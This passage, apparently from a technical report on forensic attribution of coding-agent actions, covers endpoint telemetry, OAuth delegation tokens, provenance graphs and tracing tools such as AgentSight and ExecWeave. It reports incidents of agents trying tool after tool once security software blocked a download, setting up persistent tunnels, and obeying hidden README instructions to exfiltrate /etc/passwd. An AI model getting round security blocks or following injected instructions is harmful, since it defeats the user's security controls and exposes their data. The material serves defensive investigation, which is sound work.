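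Sophos writes that the agent turned to these tools "unprompted", but its evidence consists of commands and rule hits. The user might have suggested `certutil`, or the agent might have found it on a web page. Another message from the user could have arrived during the ten-minute gap. The system record supports the claim that Codex kept trying, but it doesn't establish whose idea it was to use these tools.

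In a third example, Cursor used PowerShell to place a file in the Windows startup folder, which would have made it run whenever the user logged in. The file's name suggested a connection to an application called EZConvert. Sophos had the command line and the destination but not the script's contents, so it couldn't confirm the purpose.

Elastic describes a longer sequence of events on a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026. Claude Code was running with an option that reduces permission requests. A shell it had started kept requesting a login page at a public web address until the page responded. The shell then submitted a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending figures.

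The same session ran `cloudflared`, which can create a tunnel that gives a service on a laptop a public web address without opening the firewall to incoming connections. The session also set up LaunchAgents, files that make macOS start programs automatically. These appeared to keep the tunnel running, and one ran a check every 60 seconds.

An attacker might do all of this to keep access to a victim's computer, or a developer might do it to reach a dashboard on the laptop remotely. Elastic leaves both explanations open, partly because developers and attackers use the same free tunnel services. A status message in Cyrillic script doesn't identify anyone, though it might seem suspicious. Elastic's account contains process, file and network events but no prompts. A prompt asking the agent to put an advertising dashboard online and keep it running would make the innocent explanation much more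 likely, although an investigator would still have to check who made the request.

Even the endpoint data had gaps. The sensor recorded `cloudflared` without its arguments, so Elastic could only reconstruct what a typical command would look like. Another tunnel program, `ngrok`, appeared first under a shell and later under `launchd`, the macOS process that starts LaunchAgents. When `launchd` starts a program, the program's process ancestry does not lead back to the agent, even if the agent arranged for it to start.

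Two days earlier, `cat` had written to a file that holds Claude Code's memory for a project. Elastic suggests the agent may have been updating its memory, but the event identifies only `cat`.

Command lines can also expose information that investigators would rather not collect. In this case, the login command contained the username and password, so anyone able to search the sensor's database could have read them. Another command on the same machine retrieved Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store. This is documented behaviour, Elastic notes, even though it resembles theft.

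Both companies advise against dismissing an alert just because the parent process is a trusted agent. This seems right, because the parent process shows which program started the activity but not whether the user wanted it or whether a malicious web page had redirected the agent.

### Whose name a remote service records

A remote service identifies a caller by its credential. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program access an account without knowing its password. The program receives an access token and presents it with each request. The token is often a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so a log entry can show that a request carried a valid token but not that the token's rightful holder sent it.

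If an agent uses a developer's token, the service records the developer's name for everything the agent does with it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this sharing of credentials as common. It warns that running agents under users' accounts weakens non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people can't plausibly deny their actions. Proof of possession makes stolen tokens harder to use by tying each token to a cryptographic key. But it wouldn't necessarily distinguish a user from a local agent, because the agent may be able to use the same key.

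A company can instead give its agents a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If several agents share the account, its log distinguishes them from employees but not from one another. OpenAI's shared credential for a package server raises the same problem. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends running OpenClaw on a separate physical or virtual machine with dedicated credentials. The main aim is to limit damage, but this arrangement also makes the log easier to interpret, because the account name points to OpenClaw rather than an employee.

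Logs can still identify the user when several people share an account. AWS documents an agent whose web users all act through one role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily. AWS attaches each user's identifier to the session in a field called `sourceIdentity`, and the agent's calls to other AWS services carry the same identifier. An investigator can search CloudTrail for the identifier to find everything that user initiated. This works only if the company has configured the role to allow it.

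An OAuth token can also name both the user and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the service receives a token that identifies only the user, so it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies the user and also names the agent acting for them, in a field called `act` (short for "actor").

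Suppose the developer's coding agent starts a subagent, which then contacts a code host. The identity fields in its token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the user the work is being done for. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies an earlier actor. The standard allows services to base access decisions on the user and the current actor, but not on earlier actors, who are listed only for information. A service might have little reason to log the earlier names, although an investigator would want them.

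A program obtains such a token by sending an authorization server one token for the user and another for the actor. The actor's token is optional, and without it the result is impersonation. Even if the program sends both tokens, the server decides whether to issue one that names both parties. The audit log will show the agent's name only if the service also records the `act` field.

The table shows what a service log can prove under each arrangement, assuming that the service records all the identity information it receives.

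| Credential | Names in the log | What the log can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own token | User | Someone or something used the user's token | Whether the user or the agent acted |
| Shared service account | Service account | Something with access to the account made the request | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Shared account with the user's identifier attached | Service account and user | The service linked the session to that user | Which agent acted, if several share the account, and what the user asked for |
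| Delegated token with `act` | User and agent | The authorization server issued a token for this agent to act for this user, and someone or something used it | Whether the user requested this particular action |

Delegation improves the evidence considerably, but it records whose authority the agent acted under, not which instructions it followed. If a poisoned README led the agent to delete a repository, the log could still correctly name the developer and the agent, but the valid token would not identify the README as the cause.

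Some services mark agent activity in other ways. AWS labels requests that pass through the MCP servers it manages, so that companies can set different access rules for AI-driven and human actions. When an agent runs an ordinary AWS command in a shell, the request doesn't pass through those servers, so a missing label isn't evidence that a person acted. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* describes a separate Defender table, `CloudAppEvents`, that contains agents' tool calls and requests to models. Where that table covers an agent, an investigator may not need to infer the agent's involvement from process names and timing.

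### Current work on agent identity standards

The `act` field is older than today's AI agents, and engineers are still working out how to use it for them. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent actors across token types or to indicate what kind of entity an actor is. Without that information, a log might contain the name `test-subagent` but not show whether it was an AI agent or an ordinary program.

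For longer chains, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain as one token replaces another. They propose six formats, some of which would disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. That could protect privacy, but an investigator might then be unable to learn from the last service in a chain where the request began. Both proposals are drafts, not adopted standards.

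NIST is considering the broader question of how companies should identify agents and control their access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercially available technology. The examples would distinguish agents from people, link agents to the users they act for, and record each agent's actions under its own identity. They also asked for advice on tying an agent's action back to a human's authorization and on making the agent's logs hard to alter. The project would initially cover agents inside companies, where the operator controls more of the systems involved, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

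NIST has since published guidance on parts of the problem. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed design principles for managing agents' identities. *Back to the Future*, the first post in the same series, warned against relying too heavily on human approval. People who receive constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, which is another reason not to rely on a logged approval.

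Another goal of the February proposal is to track where user prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can consider their source before it permits an action. This would give investigators some of the information that account names and tokens lack. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the proposal had received more than 600 formal responses. The November session's description still called the project "planned".

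## Matching tool calls to processes, files and connections

An investigator who has both the transcript and the sensor's events still has to work out which events came from which tool call. The investigator can infer the links afterwards from details the two records share, such as a command or a time. Alternatively, an operator can mark the agent's work in advance so that the same identifier appears in both records. Inference needs less preparation. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to infer the links automatically, and later researchers often compare their systems with it.

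### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight runs outside the harness on the same Linux machine and uses eBPF to collect two streams of events.

AgentSight captures the text sent to and from the model by attaching probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, functions that many programs use to pass data through an encryption library such as OpenSSL. The probes copy outgoing text before it is encrypted, when a program calls `SSL_write`, and incoming text after it is decrypted, when `SSL_read` returns. Model providers often send a response in small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles. An investigator can therefore read the prompts and responses even if the harness kept no transcript. A harness with its own built-in encryption code would need probes in a different place.

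On the system side, one probe reports each program that starts, and AgentSight builds a process tree from these reports. Other probes record the system calls (requests to the kernel) that programs make to open files, make connections and run other programs. A busy machine produces far too many of these events, so a filter inside the kernel keeps only those from the agent and its descendants.

A separate program then joins the streams using three signals:

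- **Process ancestry:** the event came from a descendant of the agent's process.
- **Closeness in time:** the event came soon after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching content:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

The joined events go to a second language model, which AgentSight prompts to act as a security analyst and give a confidence score.

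In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions, which led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's accounts, and send it to a collection server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The reduction in events doesn't show how many of the links were right.

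The researchers also timed Claude Code on three tasks. With AgentSight running, it took 3.4% longer to explore a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile the repository. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without. The code-writing difference was 1.1 seconds, which could easily come from variation in how fast the model responded.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively" establish what caused what. But they report no error rate for the links and give no rule for cases where the signals disagree.

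In the invented session, process ancestry is the only signal that links the connection to 203.0.113.77 to the agent. The model issued c3 at 14:02:52, and process 4236 connected three seconds later, well outside the time window. The address appears nowhere in the model's response.

### Where process ancestry breaks

Ancestry is usually the best of the three signals because the operating system itself records which process started which. It fails when the agent sends the work to a program that is already running.

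The problem is older than AI agents. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who clicked a link in an email program. The email program started a new Firefox process, which only passed the link to a Firefox process that was already running. That older process, which was not a descendant of the email program, then downloaded the malicious file.

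Coding agents can hand over work in the same way through ordinary developer tools:

- `docker run` asks Docker's background service to start a container, so the container's processes descend from that service and not from the agent's shell.
- `crontab` adds a task to a schedule, and the scheduler starts it later. On the Mac that Elastic examined, `launchd` played this role for `ngrok`.
- `ssh build-server ./deploy.sh` runs a script on another computer, which has its own process tree.

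AgentSight's kernel filter makes these cases harder to repair. It discards events from outside the agent's process tree, so the trace would include the agent's request to Docker but not what the container did. An investigator couldn't recover those events later by comparing names or times, because AgentSight never stored them.

The service's own records can sometimes link a tool call to the process it caused. For example, `docker run -d` prints the new container's identifier, which the harness adds to the tool result. If Docker's log has the same identifier, the investigator can match the two exactly. The investigator may also be able to trace a scheduled task by its command, and a remote login by its account, source address and time.

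Ancestry also can't distinguish tool calls that share a process. In the invented session, the harness edited `download.py` from inside process 4180, where it might have handled dozens of other edits. An MCP server can likewise stay open and serve many calls. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) notes that even a subagent may share a process with its parent.

The timing of the observation also matters, because the operating system gives a child process a new parent if the original parent exits first. A sensor that recorded the child's start still has the original parent, but an investigator who lists running processes an hour later may find only the new one.

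### When names and commands do not match

Matching content works well when a tool call contains something distinctive, such as a long file path with a random identifier. It is much less useful for `git status` or `package.json`, which several agents might use within the same minute.

A script that builds a file name as it runs defeats the comparison entirely. Suppose the agent runs `python export.py`, and the script contains this line:

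```python
name = "report-" + str(date.today()) + ".csv"
```

The tool call contains `export.py` and the file event contains `report-2026-09-14.csv`, so they share no distinctive text. A person could work out the connection by reading the script. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, its text may be in the transcript, but a program that compares only the current response with the event will miss the connection.

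Network addresses cause a similar mismatch, because model responses tend to contain server names rather than numerical addresses. Without a log of the name lookup, an investigator may be unable to match the two later, since the address may belong to a different server by then.

Even the command can change on its way to the operating system. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured this by replaying shell calls from recorded sessions, after using the text of each call to identify those considered exposed to such changes. One collection had 11,982 exposed calls from 199 sessions, and no Bash call outside that group changed. For an exposed call, an exact comparison between the recorded command and the executed one could therefore miss a real link.

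### How often timing matches by chance

Closeness in time is the weakest signal, especially when several agents work at once. Suppose each agent receives a model response every 4 seconds, and the matching window lasts 0.5 seconds after each response. An unrelated event at a random moment, such as a backup program writing a file, then has a 0.5/4, or 12.5%, chance of falling inside one of a given agent's windows.

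If *n* agents respond independently, the chance that the event falls in at least one agent's window is 1 − (1 − 0.125)ⁿ. For a 0.1-second window, 0.025 replaces 0.125.

| Number of agents | 0.5-second window | 0.1-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 22% |

These figures apply when timing is the only signal. AgentSight would normally remove the backup program's event first because the program isn't a descendant of the agent. Timing matters more when ancestry doesn't help, for example when ten subagents work inside one harness.

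When an agent did cause an event, it can still be unclear which one. If one of ten agents causes a file change within half a second of its own response, there is a 70% chance that the change also falls in the window of at least one of the other nine (1 − 0.875⁹).

Real agents don't always act independently. Zheng and colleagues also monitored six subagents developing software together, and some had to wait for files that others had locked. If several agents resume when a lock is released, their windows will overlap more and cover less total time. Fewer unrelated events will then match, but when an event does come from one of the agents, it will be harder to tell which agent caused it.

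Shortening the window reduces chance matches but misses slow effects, such as the connection in the invented session. The start and end of the tool call make a better window when the harness records both. For c3, that is the 17 seconds from 14:02:52 to 14:03:09, which includes the connection. But a window that long will catch more unrelated activity, so it needs to be combined with another signal. It also won't include anything a background process does after the call returns.

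### Leaving uncertain links blank

A program that always picks the nearest match produces a complete and convincing trace even when some matches are wrong. Wong and Chen designed ExecWeave to leave a gap instead, because they consider it worse to blame the wrong agent than to admit the cause is unknown.

For each command in the session record, ExecWeave searches for processes that started shortly afterwards with a compatible program name or arguments. The search window is 3 seconds by default, but it closes earlier if the tool call finishes or another command follows. ExecWeave creates a link only if exactly one process fits. It labels the link "inferred" and "non-causal" and keeps the supporting events so an investigator can check it.

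In the invented session, only process 4231 matches `./run_tests.sh`, so ExecWeave could link it to c3. If another agent had run the same script a second later without recording its command, two processes would match and ExecWeave would make no link.

Wong and Chen tested this rule on artificial data for which they knew the right answers. When several processes fitted a tool call, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that had to choose the nearest process made false links. They then removed the true process and left one similar process behind. ExecWeave could link the tool call to that process, because the remaining data contained no evidence of the true one.

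This can happen in practice because ExecWeave's portable collector takes periodic snapshots of the running processes and misses some that start and finish between snapshots. Wong and Chen launched test processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. The collector detected 18 of 30 when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every half second. A command like `cat README.md` may finish in even less time. A sensor that receives an event whenever a process starts, as AgentSight does, doesn't have this gap.

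The portable collector also slowed the test programs by a median of 62% on the longest workload and 409% on the shortest. Where eBPF is available, an eBPF collector combined with ExecWeave's rule for ambiguous matches therefore looks like the better choice.

ExecWeave also grades the evidence for a finding from A to D and gives the finding the grade of its weakest link. For example, a system call that the collector traced to a particular process can get an A, but an inferred link from that process to a tool call gets a D, so the whole finding gets a D. An investigator's report on the invented session could usefully follow the same rule.

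### Provenance graphs and dependency explosion

A file change can depend on a long series of earlier events. Investigators represent these series as a provenance graph. *Minos* (2026) defines this as a graph whose nodes are things such as processes and files and whose edges are the dependencies between them. An edge runs from a file to any process that reads it, and from a process to any file it writes. Investigators follow the edges backwards to find the origin of something suspicious.

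A process usually has many inputs, which makes its activity difficult to trace. If a long-running process reads 40 files and then makes one upload, the graph contains 40 possible sources, because any of the files could have influenced the upload. Each file may in turn have come from a process with dozens of inputs. Researchers call this rapid growth in possible sources "dependency explosion".

In Lee and colleagues' Firefox case, the user visited 11 websites and received or viewed 14 emails in 29 minutes. The graph built from the standard Linux audit log contained 225 Firefox connections, any of which might have supplied the malicious file. The connection closest in time to the file's creation was to Google, which was not the source.

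Their remedy, a system called BEEP, divides a process's work into smaller units. Many long-running programs spend their time in a loop that waits for an input, handles it and waits again. The researchers found this structure in all 94 long-running programs they examined, including web servers, browsers and email clients. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit, so the graph can connect an output to the inputs of one pass instead of to everything the program ever read.

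BEEP finds the loops by observing the program during training runs. It also finds the instructions that pass data from one unit to another, such as those that queue a download for another part of Firefox to save. It then modifies the program to log both. In the Firefox case, the resulting graph had 23 edges instead of 354 and still led back to the right email. Across three test attacks, BEEP's graphs were 40.93 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower.

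The study also tested an existing method that divides a program's work whenever it reads from the network. This method reduced the graph to 145 edges but removed the path back to the malicious email.

*MPI*, a later system, has developers annotate a program's main tasks instead of relying on training runs, which may miss some of the program's behaviour. *SherAgent* (2026) keeps the large graph and uses a language model to rank the branches worth following. It ranked a relevant event first 95.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best older method. The comparison somewhat favours SherAgent, because the two figures measure the ranking of different things and each covers only the cases its method investigated successfully. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but a high rank doesn't establish that one event depended on another.

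### Why a model's context recreates the problem

A harness has the kind of loop that BEEP detects, and each pass would make a natural unit. But *ProPatrol* (2018), a paper on another attack-tracing system, notes that BEEP suits programs whose passes are independent. An agent's passes depend on earlier ones, because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model each time.

Suppose a harness uses its built-in reading tool on 40 files, one per pass, and then uploads a report that the model wrote. BEEP could put each file in its own unit, but the model's input for the report included the text of all 40 files, so an accurate graph still has to connect them all to the upload. Replacing the older conversation with a summary doesn't solve this, because any of the files may have influenced the summary.

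If the agent instead uploads an existing file with a command such as `curl`, the graph can show where the uploaded data came from, because the `curl` process is short-lived and reads that one file. The 40 files may still have influenced the model's choice of which file to send.

Subagents and new sessions are more useful boundaries. The parent's 40 files can influence a subagent only through its assignment or files the two share. Memory files similarly weaken the boundary between sessions because they can carry influence from one to the next.

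Some researchers track dependencies within the context itself:

- *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) uses a cautious rule. Once untrusted text enters the context, everything the model writes counts as derived from it until some process outside the model clears it. This avoids missing a dependency but soon labels nearly everything.
- *RTBAS* (2025) divides the conversation into regions and estimates which ones an output depends on. One version puts markers around the regions and asks a language model to choose. The graph becomes smaller, but its edges are now a model's judgement.
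- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which prompt or earlier tool call supplied each argument of a new call. If it can't identify the source, it labels the source unknown and treats it as hostile.

Agent-Sentry's approach would work well for a file name that the agent copied from an earlier search result. But an argument can also depend on text that doesn't contain its value, such as an instruction to choose the oldest file.

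### Following an agent's work through files

Process ancestry ends when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this case. Their system starts by marking the agent's process and uses eBPF to spread the mark according to four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
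- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked.

A file keeps its mark when it is renamed. Agent-Warden applies a rule only after the operation succeeds, so a failed attempt to read a file doesn't spread the mark.

The paper also expresses the rules in Boolean algebra. Let τ be a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every marked process or file. Let C be a table for a single event, with a one where the event connects its source to its destination and zeros elsewhere. The marks after the event are τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C), where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Everything already marked stays marked, and the destination becomes marked if the source was.

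To test this, the researchers had an agent start a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent hadn't started then read the renamed file with `cat`. Langfuse, a tool that records events from inside an agent's software, did not record the monitoring script's activity. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain, including, in one workload, a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent had finished.

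The researchers repeated one prepared scenario 30 times for each of two versions of Agent-Warden, on both an x86 computer and an ARM one, and checked that the expected links appeared. The chain was complete in every run. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a synthetic workload. The researchers did not measure how often it marks things unrelated to the agent.

It could do so quite often under the published rules. Suppose the agent edits `download.py`, and the developer then runs `cat download.py` in a separate terminal. The `cat` process reads a marked file and becomes marked. When it exits, it marks the developer's shell. Every command the developer later runs from that shell inherits the mark, so the developer's own work appears to descend from the agent's. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can create false links, but they chose it to avoid losing track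 of short-lived processes.

An investigator can reduce the confusion by examining the individual links that Agent-Warden saves, not just the mark. A link that comes only from the exit rule deserves less weight than one from a successful write.

Agent-Warden doesn't track network connections, pipes between programs or files that programs map into memory. Its marks on files exist only in memory, so they disappear on a restart and sometimes when memory runs short. It also doesn't capture prompts or tool calls, so it can't connect activity to a particular tool call by itself, though it could extend a link that AgentSight or ExecWeave had already made.

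*ActPlane* (2026) uses eBPF to enforce rules about an agent's actions, including the order of events and the flow of data. It works in the kernel because checks on tool calls miss actions that bypass the tools. Because ActPlane enforces rules, a false link could block legitimate work instead of misleading an investigator.

### Passing an identifier to child processes

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if every process had an identifier for the tool call that started it. Distributed tracing, a method for following a request through many computers, already provides a suitable format. It gives the whole request a trace ID and each operation within it a span ID.

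The identifier that Claude Code's tracing feature gives each shell command uses this format. It travels in an environment variable, a named value that a process normally hands down to its children. For c3, the variable might be:

```text
TRACEPARENT=00-8a3c60f7d188f8fa79d48a391a778fa6-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The long middle value is the trace ID, and the shorter one after it is the span ID for the tool's execution. `run_tests.sh` would receive the variable, and so would `warm_cache.py` unless something removed it. The script doesn't have to use the variable, because on Linux a sensor with enough permission can read a process's starting environment. The sensor could find the span ID for process 4236 and link the connection to c3 without comparing times or commands. The operator would have to set up the sensor to collect this variable.

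According to Anthropic, this tracing feature is in beta and off by default. Even with tracing on, Claude Code leaves out the variable by default if a company routes its model traffic through a proxy at a custom address. A separate setting restores the variable.

Claude Code also adds the identifier to HTTP requests to MCP servers, so a remote server could log it. When another program starts Claude Code through the Agent SDK, the SDK can pass in the identifier of that program's current operation, which makes the agent run part of a larger trace. Interactive sessions ignore incoming identifiers to avoid picking up an irrelevant one.

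In some cases, programs still have to pass the identifier along themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* makes application code responsible for giving it to new processes. *Backstitch* (2026) explains that a program that queues work must also make sure the worker receives the identifier. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes how tools receive it in the Copilot SDK, which developers use to build agents. Python and .NET tools receive the identifier automatically as part of their current trace, while a Node.js tool receives it as plain text and may need extra code to continue the trace.

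Environment variables are easy to lose, mostly in the same places where process ancestry fails. `sudo`, which runs a command with another account's permissions, usually removes most variables. A Docker container doesn't inherit them from the command that requested it, and a scheduled task or remote login normally starts with a new set.

The identifier can also become out of date. Suppose the agent starts a development server in c3, and a request in a later call makes that server write a file. The server's environment still contains the identifier for c3, not the later call. A malicious script could delete the variable or replace its value with one from another session. OpenTelemetry warns that other programs and users may be able to read these variables, so they shouldn't contain secrets.

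None of this helps with edits that the harness makes inside its own process, but a July 2026 change to OpenTelemetry might. *Towards Runtime-Aware Observability for Java Virtual Threads* (2026) explains that the change specifies how a program can publish the trace and span IDs for each thread's current work, which an outside tool can then read using eBPF. If a harness supported this, a sensor could look up the current span when process 4180 wrote `download.py` and find the tool call responsible. The harness would have to update the published IDs correctly whenever a thread switched to different work.

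A runtime can also create the links itself. The runtime in *Agent libOS* stores links from model calls to system calls, and the system identifies any required records missing from each chain. This works for operations that pass through the runtime, but the system isn't designed to track everything on the computer.

### Separate containers, groups and accounts

Operators can instead separate each agent session from everything else on the machine. This usually identifies the session but not the individual tool call, though programs can't undo the separation as easily as they can remove an environment variable.

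In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to collect 4,047 agent sessions for research on detecting attacks. They ran every session in a new container with its own tracing program, which followed all the processes descended from the session's first one. Each tracing program wrote to a separate log, so events from different sessions could not mix.

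They checked this in ten trials, each running three sessions at once, with a different tag for each session's test activity. None of the 8,240 events they recorded had a tag from another session, which they report as 100% precision. Thirty clean sessions are still compatible with contamination in up to about 10% of sessions, so the design of the containers is stronger evidence than the test. The test also counts only events that ended up in the wrong log, not events the tracer missed.

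This is the clearest accuracy figure among the 2026 systems, but it measures performance on a fairly easy task. A session in the collection produced about 3,500 events on average, and knowing the session doesn't show which tool call caused each one. King and colleagues also exclude agents that run directly on shared machines, agents that were already running when tracing began, and agents inside code editors or desktop applications. Many developers use agents in these ways.

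A Linux control group, a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, is a lighter option. New processes automatically join their parent's group and stay in it even if the parent exits and the kernel assigns them a new parent. A harness could create a group for each shell command and record the group's identifier with the tool call. eBPF sensors can read the current group when an event occurs, so this would reliably link most commands to the events they cause without depending on environment variables.

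If each session runs under its own account, the operating system stores that account as the owner of every file the session creates, and this record normally survives a restart. The account is also visible in ordinary logs, without special tracing software.

| Mark | What it can identify | Where it is lost or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier in the environment | Tool call | Cleared environments, containers, scheduled tasks, remote logins, long-running servers |
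| Container per session | Session | Work by services outside the container or on another machine |
| Control group per session or command | Session or tool call | Work that Docker, a scheduler or a service manager starts in another group |
| Account per session | Session | Commands run through `sudo`, and services with their own accounts |

All four marks can be lost when the agent asks another service to do the work, unless that service records who made the request. An operator could therefore combine control groups for ordinary commands with logs from Docker, the scheduler and any remote machines. The operator would still have to infer the source of any activity these didn't cover, and ExecWeave's rule of leaving ambiguous links blank would be a sensible default.

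### The missing error rate

AgentSight, ExecWeave, Agent-Warden and King and colleagues' collection don't establish how often a system links an event to the wrong tool call when several agents are working on the same computer. Wong and Chen explicitly decline to present their tests as an accuracy benchmark. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar warn that even graphs built entirely from system calls can contain errors because of missing events or faulty tracking of dependencies, so the system record isn't a perfect reference for checking those links.

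Researchers could measure the error rate by running several agents at once and putting every shell command in its own control group (cgroup). They would hide the group identifiers from the matching software, then compare its links with the groups. The tests should include scheduled tasks, containers and scripts that build file names. Where control groups fail, researchers would have to plant the correct answers separately. Investigators would need separate figures for the shares of correct, wrong and missing links, because a system can avoid almost every false link by making very few links.

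## Which text counts as the originating prompt

Suppose an investigator has traced an agent's file upload to a tool call, and the tool call to the model response that contained it. The model generated that response from its whole context, and several people and programs may have written parts of that context. To name an originating prompt, the investigator has to choose among those texts. The choice depends partly on evidence and partly on what "originating" means.

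### The candidates

| Candidate | Where to look for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Transcript | Other text can carry the same "user" label |
| System prompt | Harness settings and code, or saved requests | The vendor, the operator and the agent itself may all have written parts of it |
| Project instruction file | Version history | The current copy may differ from the one the model read |
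| Web page or other tool result | Tool result in the transcript | The live page may have changed since |
| Stored memory | Memory files | The agent may have reworded something it read elsewhere |
| Scheduled job | Job definitions and run history | A person may have asked for the job weeks earlier |
| Parent agent | The parent's transcript | Its request can look like a user's in the subagent's transcript |
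| Peer agent | Shared files and messages | It may be passing on somebody else's text |

These sources can be hard to separate. OpenClaw builds its system prompt partly from files in the agent's workspace. One of them, `AGENTS.md`, contains an instruction to read the two most recent daily memory notes at the start of each session. A sentence the agent saved on Monday can therefore affect what it does on Tuesday, and the user may never have opened `AGENTS.md`.

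The "user" label is especially misleading in a subagent's transcript, where it can mark a task written by the main agent. Suppose someone asks OpenClaw to free up disk space, and the main agent starts a subagent with the task "Delete everything in exports older than 30 days". Anyone who searched the subagent's transcript for user messages could mistake that task for a person's order to delete the files.

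An investigator can correct the mistake by finding the matching `sessions_spawn` call in the parent's transcript. The session index may also name the parent in the `spawnedBy` field. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can delete this index entry when the subagent finishes, although the subagent's transcript often stays on disk. The separate register of subagents may keep its entry for only an hour.

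The label can also affect the model's behaviour. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who reruns a subagent's session should therefore keep the original "user" label, even though it misidentifies the author.

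### Four classes of autonomy

Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. The classes work well for simple cases, but several common situations don't fit them.

One case is a reminder that the user requested. In Gruber and Hilgert's experiments, the same kind of request sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of tasks that the agent checks periodically. When the reminder goes out a week later, no user message comes just before it. Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled actions without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but here the user asked for the reminder. Before putting a scheduled action in the third class, an investigator has to find out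 who asked for the schedule.

Another case is a clear request that leaves out the method. Sophos recorded Codex trying one Windows tool after another to download the Python installer as security software blocked its attempts. If the user had written only "install Python", the instruction would have been clear. The user chose the goal but left the choice of tools to the agent, so the action belongs partly in the first class and partly in the third.

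Prompt injection is harder still, because the scheme has no class for instructions from an outsider. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to upload a file, which the agent obeys. The user didn't give the instruction or say anything that could mean it, and the agent didn't come up with the idea. The action isn't indeterminate either if the evidence clearly points to the page.

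Adding such a class would help, as would classifying the goal, method and target of an action separately. For the test run in the invented session, the developer supplied the goal, and the command came from the README. The address 203.0.113.77 came from whoever wrote `warm_cache.py` and may never have passed through the model.

### The case for the last user message

Many tools group an agent's actions under the user message that came before them, as Claude Code does with `prompt.id`. This makes it tempting to call that message the originating prompt. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

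1. An agent acts only after a user's message sets it going.
2. The latest message replaces the earlier ones as the agent's task.
3. Everything else the agent reads only helps it carry out that task.
4. The text that set the task is the origin of every action in it.

The simplified agent in *AttriGuard* (2026) ends its run when a response contains no tool calls, and resumes only when the user writes again. OpenClaw and Claude Code can start work without a new user message, because OpenClaw runs scheduled jobs and Claude Code starts some turns itself.

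The second premise fails whenever the last message is "yes, go ahead", which means little without the messages before it. In a long conversation, an earlier message such as "never touch the archive" also still applies, or at least the user would expect it to. Replacing "the last user message" with "the user's messages taken together" would make the premise more plausible, but it would no longer identify a single text.

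Prompt injection is the obvious objection to the third premise, but legitimate text can also make it false. For example, a project's instruction file might require the agent to reformat the code before every commit. If the agent then changes 200 files the user never mentioned, it has carried out a second task from the project's maintainers.

The fourth premise could serve as a definition, but it gives odd results. If a user asks for a payment to Alice and a lookup tool returns the wrong account number, the user's message is in one sense the origin of the payment, but it would be strange to call it the origin of the mistake.

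The last user message is a sensible place to start searching because it usually explains what the agent was trying to do. That message alone can't identify the originating prompt, though, and the payment example suggests that people who disagree about the origin may mean different things by "cause".

### Three senses of cause

A text is a necessary condition of an action if the action would not have happened without it. Necessary conditions are easy to find and often uninteresting. For example, the definition of the upload tool is a necessary condition of an upload, because the agent could not have called the tool without it.

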